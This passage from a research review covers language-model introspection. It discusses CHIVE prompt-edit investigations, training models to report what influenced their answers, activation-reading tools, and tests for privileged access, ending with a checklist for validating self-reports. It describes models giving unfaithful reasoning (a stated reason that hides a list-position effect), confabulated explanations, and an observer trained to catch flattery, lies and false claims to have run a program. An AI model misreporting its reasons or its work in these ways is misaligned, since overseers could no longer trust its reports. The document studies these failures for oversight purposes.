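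Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage for models' own explanations without any special training. The advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which do not reason before answering, so access to a hidden chain of thought can't fully explain it.

### CHIVE: causes that nobody planted

Planted hints are convenient, but they cover one known cause and one kind of effect. *Would this change your answer?* introduced CHIVE, short for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits, which looks for unexpected behaviour in ordinary use and then investigates its causes. It works in four steps:

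1. The target model responds 30 times to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots.
2. An investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses to a prompt.
3. The investigator proposes causes and tests them with 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. After each edit, the target responds again, and a separate model counts how often the behaviour occurs.
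4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation, and the researchers keep only investigations with high scores.

In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and 26 of 30 responses contained this kind of mistake.

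The investigator suspected the names "max" and "min", which suggest the ends of a range. Renaming them "a" and "b" reduced the errors to 1 in 30. With "upper" and "lower", the error rate was about 57%. Showing the function without the rest of the script made little difference, so the surrounding code was not the cause. The error rate was still about 73% when a comment explained what the two numbers did.

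CHIVE also found a chain of thought that gave the wrong reason. Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 responses, and mentioned in its reasoning that the show had been a big hit. When the investigator moved the show to the end of the list, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers likewise never named position as their reason for choosing a pair of stockings.

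Each investigation costs about one to two dollars and produces the investigator's written explanation, which may be partly wrong, and the measured result of each edit. The researchers turn these results into claims that an edit would change the frequency of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the frequency changed by at least 50 points and false if it changed by at most 15, and they leave out the cases in between. The false claims are hard to spot because the investigator had thought those causes plausible enough to test.

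### Yes-or-no questions and open-ended explanations

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B to judge such claims about their own responses with a yes or no. The larger model was also the investigator for its own training data, so it could not have learned from a stronger one. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the models to write the investigator's full explanation when asked why they behaved as they did.

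They then tested the models on planted cues, which the training did not target. Some prompts included the user's opinion about who was at fault in a dispute, and others were exam questions with a cue attached. The model's answer agreed with the cue in every test case, but the model might have given the same answer without it. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B reported that the cue had changed its answer.

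| | Yes-or-no: cue mattered | Yes-or-no: cue did not matter | Explanation: cue mattered | Explanation: cue did not matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's opinion, before training | 100% | 100% | 1% | 1% |
| User's opinion, after training | 82% | 9% | 84% | 82% |
| Exam cues, before training | 99% | 99% | 9% | 1% |
| Exam cues, after training | 83% | 53% | 59% | 58% |

Before training, Qwen3-8B answered yes to nearly every question about whether a cue had affected its answer, but its explanations almost never cited the cue as a reason. Training on yes-or-no claims taught it to distinguish cases where the cue had mattered from cases where it hadn't, very well for opinions and moderately well for exam cues. Training on explanations made it cite the cue more often, whether or not the cue had mattered.

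The larger model did better with explanations. Its accuracy at crediting the cue in the right cases rose from 59% to 68%. Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same transcripts as an outsider, scored 64%.

Yes-or-no training also carried over to new CHIVE investigations, including some based on simulated conversations that tested the models' safety. Both trained models came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus. But explanations of these cases from trained models helped only weak models predict the effects of edits. Stronger models made worse predictions after reading them, because the explanations confidently described specific effects that were often wrong.

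Two differences between the tasks probably account for much of this. First, a yes-or-no question names a possible cause, so the model only has to judge it, while an open question requires the model to find the cause in a long prompt. Second, the yes-or-no training labels record measured results, while the training explanations are written by another model and include error rates such as "about 87%". A model can learn to write in that style even if it can't determine the cause.

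The researchers add that the tests may understate what the models learned from explanations, because the training conversations were long and had several plausible causes, while the planted-cue prompts were short and had one obvious cue. In investigations with a single clear trigger, the trained models did mention it more often. The researchers consider this evidence preliminary because the same process produced both the training data and the test.

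### Why the same pair of models gave opposite results

In the self-against-other test on CHIVE claims, neither Qwen3-8B nor Llama 3.1 8B had an advantage in predicting itself, with 23,944 training examples about each target. Li and colleagues used the same two models, so the difference in results must come from the tasks, the labels or the training.

| | Hint removal (Li and colleagues) | CHIVE claims |
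|---|---|---|
| What the target did | Chose a letter on an exam question | Wrote a free-form response |
| What changed | One line, such as "Hint: A" | Any edit that the investigator had tried |
| What the predictor had to state | Whether the answer would change, and to what | Whether a behaviour would become much more or less common |
| Source of the label | The target's most likely answer with and without the hint | The frequency of the behaviour over many responses |
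| Advantage for Qwen predicting itself | Large | None |

The length of the answers is one possible explanation, as it is for the difference between CHIVE and the coupling experiments. A model can simulate a single letter more easily than many long responses, which is consistent with the failures Binder and colleagues found with long outputs.

*Would this change your answer?* offers two other explanations. Privileged access may be a fragile effect that appears only with some models and set-ups, as Binder and colleagues' tie on hints suggests. Or the models may need much more data on such varied tasks, because each model first has to learn how the target generally behaves, and an advantage might appear only after both have learned that. Testing the same two models on hint removal with long answers, and on CHIVE claims with one-word answers, would help distinguish these explanations.

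A newer result favours privileged access. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) gave Qwen3.6-27B a second role, an observer that answers questions about the assistant. The observer shares the assistant's weights and can use its stored activations. It was trained partly to predict the assistant's responses and partly to recognize traits that a hidden instruction had given the assistant, such as speaking like a pirate. It was then tested on new tasks, such as detecting flattery, lies and false claims to have run a program.

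The observer's average AUROC was 0.907, compared with 0.684 and 0.647 for two larger models trained on the same data. These gaps exaggerate the value of shared weights because the two larger models were weak baselines. A capable outside model that only read the transcripts, without training on this data, scored 0.828, the best of the outside models but still about 0.08 below the observer. The researchers leave open whether the observer was introspecting or had learned a good model of the assistant's behaviour.

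### Why tools that read activations did not help

If a model's own reports are unreliable, a developer might hope to get the answer from its activations. The CHIVE researchers tested this by having Opus 4.8 judge claims about Gemma 3 27B, with or without one of three tools for interpreting activations. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks it down into a few labelled features.

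None of the tools improved the predictions. Opus scored an AUROC of 0.814 from the transcript alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with a tool. The result was similar for Qwen3-8B as the target and for GPT-5.5 as the predictor. Gemini 3.1 Pro did clearly worse with two of the tools, falling from 0.793 to 0.654 with the natural-language autoencoder.

The tools usually described both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but a reader could already see these in the transcript. The predictor needed the connection between them, which the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions included in only three of 479 cases where the edit changed the behaviour.

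The tools could also mislead Opus. Gemma once invented a request about a streamer called "xqc" after a user asked about streamers' goals. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt, and changing that setting removed the behaviour. Without help, Opus noticed where the name came from. But the autoencoder described Gemma as listing famous streamers, and Opus then wrongly concluded that the setting did not matter.

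These tools had worked in earlier tests on models with implanted behaviours. In these models, a hidden habit often shows up as a concept unrelated to the conversation, so a tool that lists active concepts can reveal it. The causes that CHIVE finds are ordinary parts of the prompt, which is another reason not to expect results with implanted behaviours to carry over to natural ones.

The predictors were allowed to read activations but not to change them or edit the prompt, because either would have come close to running the experiment itself. In their summary of *Would this change your answer?*, the researchers conclude that such tools may still detect what a model represents, but that their output is only suggestive evidence about what caused its behaviour.

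### Two conditions for introspection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that even a well-controlled success may not show introspection. They set two conditions:

- **Privileged access:** The report has to depend on internal states in a way that the input alone can't explain.
- **Second-order computation:** The report has to come from a representation about another representation, such as "my answer was a guess". An internal state that merely influences what the model writes is not enough.

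Suppose a program prints "my activations were altered" whenever its activations grow unusually large. It would detect many real alterations and meet the condition of privileged access, but it would lack second-order computation because it would not represent anything about its own states. Nobody could distinguish it from a system that had such representations using its reports alone.

To test for privileged access, Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues. Ji-An's team had sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, shown the model some sentences with their group labels, and had it label others. The model succeeded, but not necessarily by knowing its own activations. The sentences described good and bad deeds, such as telling a crying baby "I loved her" or "I hated her", so the model could have labeled them by judging the deeds.

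Singh and colleagues applied two input-only controls. In the first, they gave a simple classifier only the fixed lists of numbers that represent words before the model's layers process them, and it predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. In the second, they defined the groups by an arbitrary direction in the activations that no longer corresponded to good and bad deeds, and the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label.

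In Lindsey's concept-injection experiments, Claude sometimes noticed and named a concept added to its activations. These experiments pass such controls by design, because the text is the same with and without the injection. Singh and colleagues object that every trial was either normal or injected, so a model that only noticed something odd would have given the same answers as one that recognized a change to its activations.

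They therefore added a "gaslight" condition, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept but did not alter its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had reproduced Lindsey's pattern on normal and injected trials, but they often labelled the gaslight trials as injections too. That could be a reasonable choice when the only alternative is "nothing happened", so the researchers also offered "the prompt was manipulated" as an answer. Llama then performed near chance and mostly chose injection, while Qwen mostly chose "nothing happened".

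Singh and colleagues could not test Claude this way, because its activations are not accessible outside Anthropic. They also accept that a model might monitor its states without knowing where a disturbance came from. They therefore conclude only that success at telling injected trials from normal ones does not establish introspection.

### Does a useful report need either condition?

Binder and colleagues set a weaker standard, requiring only that a model report, by any method, something about itself that a stronger model with the same information can't. A model that simulates its own answer meets this standard without any second-order computation. Some philosophers wouldn't require privileged access either. Peter Carruthers, for example, argues that people learn about their own minds through the same kind of inference they apply to other people's minds. Singh and colleagues dispute the claim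 that models can inspect their own hidden states, but not that models might have self-knowledge of this inferential kind.

The lower standards are often the right ones for judging reports. A good guess may be enough for a user, while a monitor looking for rare misbehaviour needs reports based on privileged access. Neither use requires second-order computation.

The gaslight result still shows why a model should report only what the mechanism behind the report can distinguish. If a model detects only that something is odd but reports that someone has tampered with its activations, an investigator will look for the cause in the wrong place.

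### A checklist for trained reports

A developer can run the following checks in order, starting with the cheapest. Each exposes a different kind of confabulation.

1. **Test the model before training it to report.** If the untrained model gives the same reports, they may come from the wording of the question or from common sense. This exposes stock explanations that almost any model would give. For an implanted behaviour, the developer should also question a copy of the model that doesn't have it.
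2. **Count both kinds of error.** The developer should measure separately how often the model misses a real influence and how often it reports one that wasn't there, or use a score such as G-mean or Phi-CCT that takes both into account. This exposes blanket confessions and blanket denials. Qwen3-8B's trained explanations fail here, because they credited the user's opinion almost as often when it made no difference.
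3. **Use new cues and new tasks.** The test should include cues that favour correct answers, cues that argue against an answer, and influences that nobody planted. This exposes rules of thumb that work only on the training data, such as blaming the professor whenever an answer looks wrong. Repeating the test after the model's behaviour has changed also exposes memorized descriptions of the old behaviour, which is what research on introspective coupling looks for.
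4. **Compare the model with outside predictors.** One outsider should train on the same data as the model, and the developer should repeat the comparison with the roles swapped. Another should be the strongest available model reading the same transcript without that training. This exposes the confabulation that Nisbett and Wilson described, an account based on a good theory of how such a mind usually works. If the outsiders do as well, the developer should treat the reports as forecasts.
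5. **Change the internal process and see whether the report follows.** The controls should include sham runs, random changes that disrupt the model equally, and prompts that produce a similar effect through the text. This exposes a vague sense that something is odd presented as knowledge of a specific cause. It can also expose a correct description stored separately from the behaviour, if the developer changes the process behind the behaviour and the report stays the same. Attribution similarity can suggest where to look, but only an intervention shows that the report depends on the process.
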